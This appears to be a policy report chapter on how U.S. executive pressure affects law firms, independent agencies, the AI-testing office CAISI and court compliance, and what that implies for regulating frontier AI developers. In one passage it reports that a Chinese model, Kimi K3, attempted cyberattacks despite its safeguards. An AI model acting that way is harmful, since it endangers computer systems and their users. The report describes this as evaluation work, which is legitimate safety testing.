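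Automatic approval has to depend on passing the test. If the law approved every model after 30 days without a decision, the donor's friends in government could approve the dangerous model by letting the deadline pass, and an understaffed office could do so by accident. The laboratory also has to be independent, because officials who control its accreditation could close a strict laboratory and license a more lenient one.

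Published tests are better at protecting harmless models from being blocked than at stopping dangerous ones. A critic of the administration can release a model that passes without help from officials, but if a donor releases a model that failed, someone has to enforce the law. If federal officials refuse, the law needs to let someone else sue, such as a state attorney general or an affected water utility.

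A fixed test can also miss dangers that its designers did not foresee. A model that is very bad at hacking would pass these trials, even though it might be very useful to someone making a biological weapon. The government would still need an emergency power for such cases, and the developer would again depend on an official's judgement while an emergency order lasted.

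## The executive orders against law firms: why some targets settled and others sued

About a year before OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, America's largest law firms also had to decide whether to give in to the government. In the spring of 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against firms whose clients or lawyers had opposed him. Four firms sued and won in the district courts. Nine others promised a total of $940 million in free legal work, and eight of them settled before Trump had issued an order against them. The firms that settled employ some of the best litigators in the country and had a strong case, so their reasons for giving in matter to any company that expects the courts to protect it.

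### The orders and their penalties

The four orders that ended up in court imposed nearly identical penalties, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) sets out:

- Agencies had to suspend the security clearances of everyone at the firm while they reviewed them.
- Federal contractors had to disclose any business they did with the firm, and agencies had to end contracts that involved its services, as far as the law allowed.
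- Agencies had to limit the employees' access to federal buildings and officials where it conflicted with national security or other American interests, and could not hire them without a waiver.
- Civil rights officials had to examine large law firms for racial discrimination in hiring and promotion.

The president accused all four firms of racial discrimination. His other grounds concerned their clients and the people they employed.

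| Firm and date of the order (2025) | Some of the other stated grounds | Ruling for the firm (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie, 6 March | Hired the research company behind a dossier on Trump in 2016; challenged state election laws | Judge Beryl Howell, 2 May |
| Jenner & Block, 25 March | Took "partisan" cases; rehired a prosecutor from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election | Judge John Bates, 23 May |
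| WilmerHale, 27 March | Took cases on immigration and elections; employed Mueller himself | Judge Richard Leon, 27 May |
| Susman Godfrey, 9 April | Brought election cases; funded groups that the president considered harmful to the military | Judge Loren AliKhan, 27 June |

The contracting rule was the most dangerous penalty because it gave a firm's clients a reason to drop it. Howell (2025), in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, found that Perkins Coie's fifteen largest clients all held federal contracts or subcontracts and supplied almost a quarter of its revenue. Jenner earned 40 percent of its income from government contractors, according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025). The government could therefore do both firms great harm without being an important client of either.

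The penalties also fit the accusations poorly. The lawyers who had hired the research company in 2016 had left Perkins Coie at least three years before the order. One stated ground for the order was an $8,700 court sanction against the firm's lawyers. The clearance suspension covered two employees who needed their clearances for duty as military reservists.

### The rulings and the appeal

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March, and Judge Howell temporarily blocked parts of the order the next day. WilmerHale won a temporary restraining order on the day it sued. All four judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, later ruled that the orders violated the Constitution. Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that the president had picked Jenner because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed.

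On appeal, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that a president may tell agencies to investigate discrimination, which they must do anyway. It also argued that agencies had not yet carried out the rules on contracting and building access, and that the insulting opening section was only the president's own speech. The first argument is reasonable on its own. The speech argument is weaker, because government lawyers had told Judge Howell that the contracting and personnel rules "fundamentally flow from" the findings in that section. The argument that agencies had not yet acted is also weak, because a contractor choosing a law firm will not wait to see whether an agency enforces a rule.

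The government's best argument concerns security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that outsiders cannot second-guess the executive's judgement about whom to trust with secrets. The government's lawyer told the appeals judges that courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if that reason was the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). Paul Clement, who represented the firms, replied that the executive normally weighs thirteen factors for each person and had weighed none of them here.

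This argument matters to AI developers because classified work requires clearances. *Egan* concerned an individual, but its reasoning could well extend to a company. If the government won on this point, it could shut a developer out of classified work without using the procurement statutes that Defense Secretary Hegseth relied on against Anthropic.

On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeal in all four cases, then reversed itself, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* recounts. A panel of two Obama appointees and Neomi Rao, who later voted against Anthropic, heard the appeal on 14 May. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks, but coverage of the firms in July still mentioned only their district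 court victories.

### What the settlements bought

Paul Weiss settled first, on 20 March 2025. It promised $40 million of free work for causes the administration supported, and the president withdrew an order he had issued days before. The next three firms to settle promised $100 million each, and in April four very wealthy firms promised $125 million each, according to the ABA Journal.

A judge had already blocked parts of the Perkins Coie order when Paul Weiss settled, so its lawyers knew that suing could work. But they were more worried about losing business. Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, suggested to colleagues that partners and clients might have left without a deal, according to The New York Times' *Why Big Law Firms Aren't Standing Together Against Trump's Assault* (2025). A large law firm has few assets besides its people, and a few partners who bring in the most business can take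 it elsewhere within months. The richest firms had the most to lose from such departures, and Lat points out in *Trump Executive Orders Expose—And Exploit—Biglaw Vulnerability* that the firms that settled had much higher average profits per partner than the firms that fought.

The deals are weak. Veteran lawyers told Michigan Public (2025) that they did not appear to be legally valid, and Howell noted that the published terms seemed only to postpone the threat of an order. It is also unclear how much of the promised work the firms have done (Masnick, 2026, *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*). A weak deal may suit a firm that hopes to do little, but the president can still ask for more.

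In July 2026 the Justice Department renewed the pressure on law firms by subpoenaing thirteen of them for records and for depositions of their leaders. The American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' organization, had sought the same records from Boris Epshteyn in its lawsuit to stop the campaign against law firms. Epshteyn, the president's personal lawyer, had negotiated the deals without holding a government job. The department had tried to block the association's request before it subpoenaed the firms. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign*, the firms that settled risk provoking a new executive order if they challenge the subpoenas.

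The four firms that sued received subpoenas too, so winning in court did not end the pressure either. But they have injunctions against the original orders, whereas the nine that settled have only the president's goodwill. The victories also protected other firms, which got much of the benefit of litigation that the four paid for. *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) reported in March that the president had not targeted another law firm since the judges ruled.

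### How the two groups fared

The best comparison of firms that settled with those that did not uses the change in the number of lawyers at fourteen firms between March and September 2025. Lat, in *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*, found an average fall of 4.9 percent at the nine firms that settled and 2.8 percent at the five targets that did not. Four of those five sued, while Covington & Burling, which received a narrower presidential memorandum, neither sued nor settled. The hundred highest-earning American firms shrank by 1.7 percent on average, slightly less than either group.

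With so few firms, other causes could easily explain the gap between the firms that settled and those that sued. Milbank, which settled, grew by 5 percent, while Perkins Coie, which sued, shrank by 8 percent. A&O Shearman lost a tenth of its lawyers after settling, but it had announced a cut in partners before Trump was elected. The clearest sign that settling hurt a firm comes from Paul Weiss. More than 260 lawyers left in the year after its deal, 70 percent more than in the previous year, according to Strom, but some of them may have left because the firm was moving away from litigation.

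Settling with the president did not win over every client. Best Law Firms' *How Law Firms Respond to Executive Orders May Cost Them Clients* relays a newspaper report that Morgan Stanley's lawyers wanted to give work to firms that had not signed deals. Still, the ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements and others* cites a recruiter who said that fewer partners had changed firms because of the orders than one might expect. Neither choice ruined a large firm. But the firms that sued had court orders protecting them almost from the start, so their experience does not prove that Paul Weiss's fears were unreasonable.

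People who needed free lawyers probably lost more than any of the firms. Soon after the orders, a lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that the large firms the center usually worked with had stopped taking new cases. Eighteen scholars told the appeals court that leaders in backsliding democracies target lawyers to weaken their opponents, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). On that view, the orders can weaken the president's opponents even if every judge rejects them.

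### The rule against retaliation

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for protected speech. A person who sues for retaliation generally has to show that the speech was protected, that the government did something serious enough to deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a reason for it. As in Anthropic's case, the government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway. Officials may criticize a speaker as harshly as they like, as long as they do not use the state's power to punish or silence the speaker.

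The leading recent case began under a Democratic administration in New York. After a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, pressured companies that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she privately met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's, which had broken New York insurance law, and offered to go easy on those violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputational risk of working with the NRA.

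In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may not do through a third party what she could not do directly. The insurers had broken the law, and Vullo had the power to pursue them for it, but she could not use that power to make them drop a client because of its views. The American Civil Liberties Union, which disagrees with the NRA about guns, represented it.

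Howell relied on *Vullo* when she struck down the Perkins Coie order. The contracting rule put pressure on clients in much the same way as Vullo's alleged offer put pressure on insurers. Hegseth's announcement that defence contractors must stop doing business with Anthropic worked similarly. A safety regulator could use the same tactic. Almost any AI developer will have made some paperwork error, and the regulator could offer to overlook it if the developer stopped funding a critic of the government. People of any political sympathy could be targeted this way.

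*Vullo* also shows how slow the remedy can be. The NRA sued in 2018 and won at the Supreme Court six years later. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. The law firms won within months, partly because the president published his reasons, whereas a regulator who makes an offer in a private meeting leaves a judge much less written evidence.

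### Why firms settle one at a time

The political scientist Barry Weingast analysed this kind of problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of some citizens and so has to back down if every group opposes an abuse. But the ruler can abuse one group and leave the others alone, or share the gains with them. A group that resists alone suffers for it and still fails to stop the abuse, so each group's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

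In a hypothetical example, the government makes the same demand of four equal law firms, and giving in costs each firm $50 million. Resisting alone is very expensive because clients can move to a competitor that has settled. The cost falls as more firms resist, since clients have fewer settled firms to move to.

| Number of firms resisting | Loss to each firm that resists | Loss to each firm that settles | Best choice for a firm that is resisting |
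|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 million | $50 million | Settle |
| 2 | $70 million | $50 million | Settle |
| 3 | $35 million | $50 million | Keep resisting |
| 4 | $10 million | None has settled | Keep resisting |

Settling is no longer a firm's best choice once it can count on two others to resist. If three firms resist, the fourth cuts its loss from $50 million to $10 million by joining them. The example therefore has two stable outcomes. Either all four firms settle and lose $200 million in total, or all four resist and lose $40 million in total. Every firm prefers the second outcome, but a firm that resists alone loses $120 million.

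The outcome depends on what each firm expects the others to do. Suppose a firm thinks each of the other three will independently resist with the same probability. Its expected loss from resisting is below $50 million only if that probability is above about 55 percent. A firm that thinks each competitor is equally likely to resist or give in should therefore give in, even though it knows all four would be better off if they all resisted.

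Two changes to the example would make resistance easier. First, if a judge quickly blocks the penalties and cuts the loss from resisting alone to $45 million, a single firm can fight without allies. This is roughly what happened to the four firms that sued. Second, if settling has an even chance of leading to a demand for another $50 million, its expected cost rises to $75 million, and a firm needs only one ally. Law firms may have learned something about the expected cost of settling from the subpoenas of 2026.

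A government can also target one firm first, so that the firms don't all face the choice at once. Suppose it targets firm A and will stop only if B, C and D all support A. Supporting A would cost B $15 million by angering the government, while staying out would earn B $10 million from clients who leave A. If the government later targets B, B will lose $50 million. Even if B is sure that C and D will support A, it should join them only if it thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of being targeted later. If B could not gain any of A's clients, that threshold would fall to 30 percent.

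*Why Coordinated Resistance by Law Firms to The Trump Administration's Targeted Executive Orders* (Amar and Mazzone, 2025) describes the same coordination problem among real law firms. Press reports said competitors were poaching Paul Weiss's clients after its order, and only about ten of the hundred largest firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie. Weingast's solution is a clear line that everyone recognizes in advance, so that each group knows when the others will react. Lawyers had such a line, since hardly anyone defended the orders as wholly constitutional, but most large firms still stayed out, apparently because they didn't trust their competitors to act.

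### What carries over to frontier developers

The market for frontier models has the same weakness, because customers can switch and competitors profit from a target's trouble, as OpenAI did with its quick Pentagon deal. The only recorded support for Anthropic from inside rival laboratories came from individual employees. This is at most weak evidence of how the companies would behave next time, but it is consistent with how the law firms behaved.

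Developers have a harder problem than the law firms in one respect. The government wanted to weaken the law firms, but it wants to use the developers' models, and one willing supplier may be enough. To adapt the invented example, suppose each developer that resists loses $70 million if at least one rival accepts the government's terms, and $10 million if all four refuse. If three developers resist and the fourth accepts, each of the three loses as much as it would by resisting alone. A developer should therefore resist only if it thinks each of its three rivals is more than about 69 percent likely to do the same.

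But a developer with a clearly better model has power that no law firm had. The government can replace one good litigator with another, but White House officials stayed interested in Anthropic's Mythos model even while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. Because there are few competing developers, it is also easier to notice which ones have given in. The advantage of having a better model lasts only until a rival catches up, which may take a few months.

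The law firms' victories only partly carry over to AI companies. Judges had extra reasons to protect lawyers, including clients' constitutional right to counsel, and the president had openly condemned the firms' past cases. Anthropic's dispute began when it refused to accept a contract term, which the D.C. Circuit treated as commercial conduct rather than speech. An official who has read the law firm rulings would also know to leave such open condemnation out of the next order.

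Developers who wanted to act together would have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amar and Mazzone argue that law firms could lawfully have agreed to resist, because the First Amendment protects joint efforts to influence the government, including through lawsuits, and some political boycotts. That argument is much stronger for a joint brief than for a joint refusal to sell. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Developers insisting on a ban on mass surveillance could say that their case was different because they wanted no money from it, but they would have to defend that distinction against the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, both part of the government they were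 refusing to supply.

It would be safer for each developer to decide separately, and announce in advance, that it will file a brief whenever the government punishes a competitor for its speech. This promise requires little of a developer until a competitor is punished, and it gives the others a reason to expect support, though it would not stop a rival from taking the contract.

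## The Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies

Frontier developers would need their rivals' support less if their regulators could refuse a president's request to punish one of them. For more than a century, Congress tried to give regulators that freedom by setting up independent agencies, whose leaders the president could not fire at will. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not allow such limits on firing at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The Court's reasoning covers most similar agencies and would cover almost any AI regulator that could license or punish developers.

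### How an independent agency was meant to work

The FTC, founded in 1914, is a typical independent agency. It has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president picks the chair and, with the Senate's consent, fills vacancies. But the law let him dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress first used this formula in 1887 for a commission to regulate railways, and later for dozens of others, including those that oversee nuclear power and dangerous consumer products.

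When five members serve seven-year terms, fewer than three seats on average fall vacant during a four-year presidency. A new president would therefore need most of a term to replace a majority, unless members resigned early. Even then, two seats would be left for people outside the president's party, who could read the same files as the majority and publish a dissent. The design depended on removal protection, because without it a president could dismiss members for their votes.

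### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the previous chair resigned, as is customary. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018, and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

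Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which concerned the same agency and the same statutory wording. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and did not involve executive power.

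The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), with Chief Justice John Roberts writing for six justices. He reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws. If the president cannot fire a subordinate, he cannot answer for what that person does, and voters who object have nobody to vote out. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789 and that the Court confirmed it in a 1926 case about a postmaster.

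Roberts argued that the FTC plainly exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies were ever free of politics, because officials whom the president cannot fire tend to defer to Congress instead. He saw no natural limit to the arrangement, since if Congress could protect the FTC's leaders from being fired, it could also protect those of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department.

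Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the modern government on the understanding that Congress could restrict it. She also explained that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party, as Trump had at the FTC, which was down to two commissioners by the time of the ruling. Enough firings could leave a commission with only its chair. She admitted that neither she nor the majority could know whether presidential control would bring accountability or oppression, and thought this a reason to leave the choice to elected politicians.

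Roberts's argument is most convincing for broad policies that voters can see, such as how strictly to police mergers. It is weaker for decisions about a single company. Few voters will hear that officials have left a licence application unanswered for six months, and a president in a second term will not face voters again. Sotomayor's position also has a weakness, because long protected terms can keep a governing party's own people in charge of an agency, as they did at Hungary's media regulator. Under the majority's rule, a new president can at least remove such officials on the first day.

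Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but noted that Congress had given these agencies broad power to make rules and judge cases on the understanding that the president would not control them. Now that he does, Gorsuch wants the courts to return those powers to Congress and the judiciary. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss expect the decision to encourage challenges to those powers. An AI regulator with a loose mandate to prevent "unacceptable risk" could therefore lose both its leaders' protection from removal and its power to make rules, through separate lawsuits.

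### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms. The president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. The president posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" on social media and announced her dismissal within days. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she challenged the dismissal.

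*Trump v. Cook* (2026) left that order in place by five votes to four. Only Roberts, who wrote both opinions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Court held that judges may review a president's claim to have cause, and that the cause must be substantial. It must show that a governor is unfit for the job and cannot just be an excuse to appoint someone "more congenial". Before firing a governor, a president must also explain the evidence, offer some way to respond and set a deadline for the response, requirements that a social media post did not meet.

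Roberts justified the exception for the Federal Reserve with history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders, not the president, controlled most of their directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin the nation's credit. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve follows that tradition, which did not have to stay "trapped in amber" as the economy grew. The Federal Reserve also sets its own budget, and its regional banks are privately owned.

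The distinction is not fully convincing. The Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the executive power that made the FTC's protection unlawful. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The government had not disputed that the Federal Reserve's protection was constitutional, but Roberts addressed the question because Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in dissent and because, Roberts said, silence would unsettle an important financial institution.

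Cook's position is still uncertain because the Court did not decide whether the president has cause to remove her. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* notes that he could try again. But the ruling gave her the right to keep doing her job while the courts considered her case, a right Slaughter lacked for most of her lawsuit.

### How much formal independence is worth

Research on other countries suggests that legal independence helps but does not guarantee independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared central banks in up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the bank's head changed was a better indicator of its actual independence than the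 law. A likely explanation is that legal independence predicts actual independence only where governments usually follow the law.

Studies of regulators differ on how much legal independence matters. Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice among Western European agencies. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) compared a larger and more varied group of agencies and found that legally independent ones tended to be more independent in practice. Both findings can be true, since legal independence may help on average and still fail in many agencies.

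*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments in sixteen Western European countries and found that the more formal independence an agency had, the more likely the government was to appoint someone with ties to a governing party. Ministers have more reason to appoint someone loyal if they will not be able to give that person orders later.

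The loss of removal protection in *Slaughter* matters because presidents had rarely tested it for ninety years. But the protection is least reliable when an executive is unwilling to respect it. The statutory protection was still in force when President Trump fired Slaughter. He also dismissed dozens of other protected officials before the Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

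### What an AI regulator could still have

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an "independent oversight body" for AI in 2023. Their framework, which Blumenthal's office published, would require companies that develop advanced general-purpose models to register with the body and obtain a licence. To get one, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies, would run a public database of models and incidents, and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. People harmed by AI could also sue.

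The framework does not specify who would appoint the body's leaders or could dismiss them. Its strong conflict-of-interest rules protect the body from the companies it regulates, not from the president. In 2023 Congress could have filled the gap by copying the FTC's rules on appointment and dismissal. That option is no longer available, but many other features of the design survive.

| Feature | Position after *Slaughter* | What a hostile president could still do |
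|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for leaders | Almost certainly void, because the body would license and punish companies | Fire them for any reason |
| Fixed terms and party balance | The ruling did not strike them down, but they no longer prevent a firing | Fire members of the other party and leave their seats empty |
| Funding outside the annual budget | Unaffected | Appoint leaders who will not spend it |
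| A duty to publish | Unaffected | Publish late, or leave out embarrassing findings |
| Expert staff with civil service protection | Valid for now, but the Court left its future unclear | Move experts to other work |
| Penalties that only a court can impose | Unaffected | Decline to bring cases |
| Lawsuits by states and injured people | Unaffected | Ask Congress to forbid them |
| A technical office that works for Congress | Valid if it only investigates and reports | Refuse to give it information |

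Job protection for staff is the least certain of the surviving features. The Court did not say whether the president may directly fire "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders, or ordinary civil servants. At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of his argument applied to inferior officers. A model evaluator who can be fired for an unwelcome test result is not much more independent than the agency's head.

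Including removal protection in an AI law also creates a risk if the Court later strikes that protection down. In earlier cases the Court struck out the unlawful protection and left the rest of the statute intact. If it did the same with an AI regulator, the president would gain full control of a licensing power that Congress had meant to keep from him. Congress could write that the licensing power ends if the protection does. A court would probably respect such a clause, but then one successful lawsuit could leave the country with no AI licensing.

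Voting rules are a more promising safeguard. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to approve an action. Suppose an AI commission has five members, with no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to refuse a licence or fine a developer. The president's party could not punish a critic on its own, even if the president fired the other two members, because its three members would still be one vote short.

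The same rule would stop the commission from acting against a dangerous model made by the president's friends. Automatic approval for models that pass a published test would at least keep a deadlocked commission from holding back harmless models. A president could also nominate a loyal supporter who belonged to no party, and only the Senate could block the appointment.

### Could Congress build a Federal Reserve for AI?

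A lawyer could make a respectable argument for an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Reserve. A model's safety certificate, like a currency, is useful only if people trust it. If buyers suspect that officials approve their friends' models, even an accurate certificate loses its value. The founders could not have created an AI regulator, but Roberts said that the central bank need not keep its eighteenth-century form.

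The argument would probably fail. The Congressional Research Service reads the two rulings together as suggesting that the Court will look for an early American precedent, and the First Bank is a precedent for keeping money out of politicians' control. Public trust matters just as much to nuclear safety, yet the reasoning in *Slaughter* appears to cover the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kavanaugh, whose vote decided *Cook*, stressed that the central bank's status had long been settled, and a new agency's would not be. Giving the AI job to the Federal Reserve would be no safer, because Sotomayor has already asked what happens when Congress adds functions that the early banks never had.

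A body without power over companies has a better chance of remaining independent. Roberts distinguished suing to enforce the law from "investigative and informative" work that helps Congress, and noted that some organizations Congress charters, including the Boy Scouts and a society of florists, have no executive power. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluation. It objects that safety claims now rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen.

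If Congress created such a clearinghouse and limited it to accrediting laboratories, paying for tests and publishing results, it could plausibly protect its leaders from the president. But if a law gave the results legal force, for example by automatically keeping a model that failed a test off the market, the government could argue that the clearinghouse was exercising executive power. Its constitutional claim to independence weakens as its findings become more binding on developers.

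### What happened to CAISI

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has never been formally independent. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's scientific agency. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His reason, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*, was that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The center kept testing models, but its new mission also included defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

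Its access to models depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and on 5 May 2026 Commerce announced agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Commerce then deleted the details from its website without explanation, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. Some federal officials had questioned the policy, arguing that foreign spies would target any office with early access to frontier models, a reasonable worry that deleting the details does not address.

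The center's leadership changed just as abruptly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director after four days in April 2026, while the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick in a letter to explain both departures.

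In June, a week after the president's order on frontier models, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. The reported instruction covered public reports in general. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, but an assessment can give a model's overall score without explaining how to repeat the attack.

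Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, also objected. He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible. He argued in a letter that open findings help other researchers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

The halt was not complete. In July NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Scale AI and the center also developed a test of dangerous chemistry abilities, which the company released in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), whose headline apparently uses a newer name for the center. But on 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the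 US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center's staff answered to the White House, and that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

*Slaughter* made no difference here because CAISI's director never had removal protection. No statute required the center to publish anything, so a researcher who wanted the missing reports had no law to enforce. On 25 June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish or rename. It would also need to require publication of each assessment by a fixed date, let officials withhold only dangerous technical details, and specify who may sue over a missed deadline to prevent another instruction like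 the one in June.

Joint testing offers some protection without a new law. Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, so the British government also knew the results. Unless the testing agreement forbids it, a foreign partner can publish its own findings when the American government will not. But it can publish findings only on models it has tested, and American developers may hesitate to give a foreign government access if their own government dislikes it.

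## Court orders the US executive delayed or disobeyed

If Congress required CAISI to publish its assessments, an outsider could ask a judge to order the release of a late one, but officials would still have to carry out the order. The government largely obeyed the injunctions that Anthropic and the law firms won. However, since January 2025 judges have found violations of court orders in well over a thousand cases, nearly all brought by immigrants in detention. None of the cases with violations concerned AI, but they are the best available evidence of how American officials respond to orders they dislike.

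### Why governments usually obey

American judges command no troops and control no money. Bradley and Siegel (2026), in *The Supreme Court Under Threat*, give several reasons why presidents obey them anyway. Legal training and habit lead most officials to treat obedience as part of the job. A president who defies a judge can also lose support if the public trusts the courts. Judges also help presidents by enforcing federal law, and they can protect the president's party after it loses power. The need for that protection weakens as democratic backsliding advances, because an executive that has tilted elections far enough no longer expects to lose.

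Disobeying a court hurts a president politically only if people find out. The political scientist Georg Vanberg, who studied Germany's constitutional court, argued that politicians are more likely to evade a ruling when voters are unlikely to notice. Jeffrey Staton described how Mexico's Supreme Court publicized its decisions, which makes evasion easier to spot. Clifford Carrubba applied similar reasoning to international courts, where other governments do much of the monitoring.

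Whether a government benefits from disobeying a court order depends partly on how likely the public is to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 20 points by disobeying but loses 100 to public anger if people notice. It does better by obeying if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If trust in the courts falls and the government would lose only 50 points, that threshold rises to 40 percent. A judge can do little about public trust but can often make disobedience easier to see.

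In early 2026, Judge Michael Farbiarz in New Jersey ordered the government to review its own compliance with court orders in habeas cases, in which detainees ask a judge to rule that their detention is unlawful. A senior Justice Department official reported 52 violations across 547 cases since December 2025, or about one for every ten cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Officials had moved detainees out of the state despite orders not to, and had deported one person in violation of an order.

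Pompilio and Wittes (2026) point out in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders* that many of those violations had left no trace in the public case records. The judges would probably never have learned of them without the review. However, the government conducted the review itself, and another judge later called its list incomplete. The review also cannot show that officials broke orders because nobody was looking, since overworked lawyers make mistakes too. But it does show that counting only the violations judges notice understates the total.

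### The deportation flights

On 15 March 2025 James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, barred the administration from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. He also said in court that the planes should turn around. Two planeloads of migrants still went to El Salvador, where the authorities held them for four months in a prison notorious for violence. The government says it obeyed the order "as it was best construed", according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation flights* (2026).

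The Supreme Court soon held that the migrants had sued in the wrong court. But people must normally obey an order until a court sets it aside, so Boasberg kept investigating and found probable cause that the government had committed criminal contempt. A D.C. Circuit panel threw out that finding by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Gregory Katsas thought the order was too unclear to support criminal contempt, and Neomi Rao thought Boasberg had intruded on foreign affairs. Katsas and Rao later ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic.

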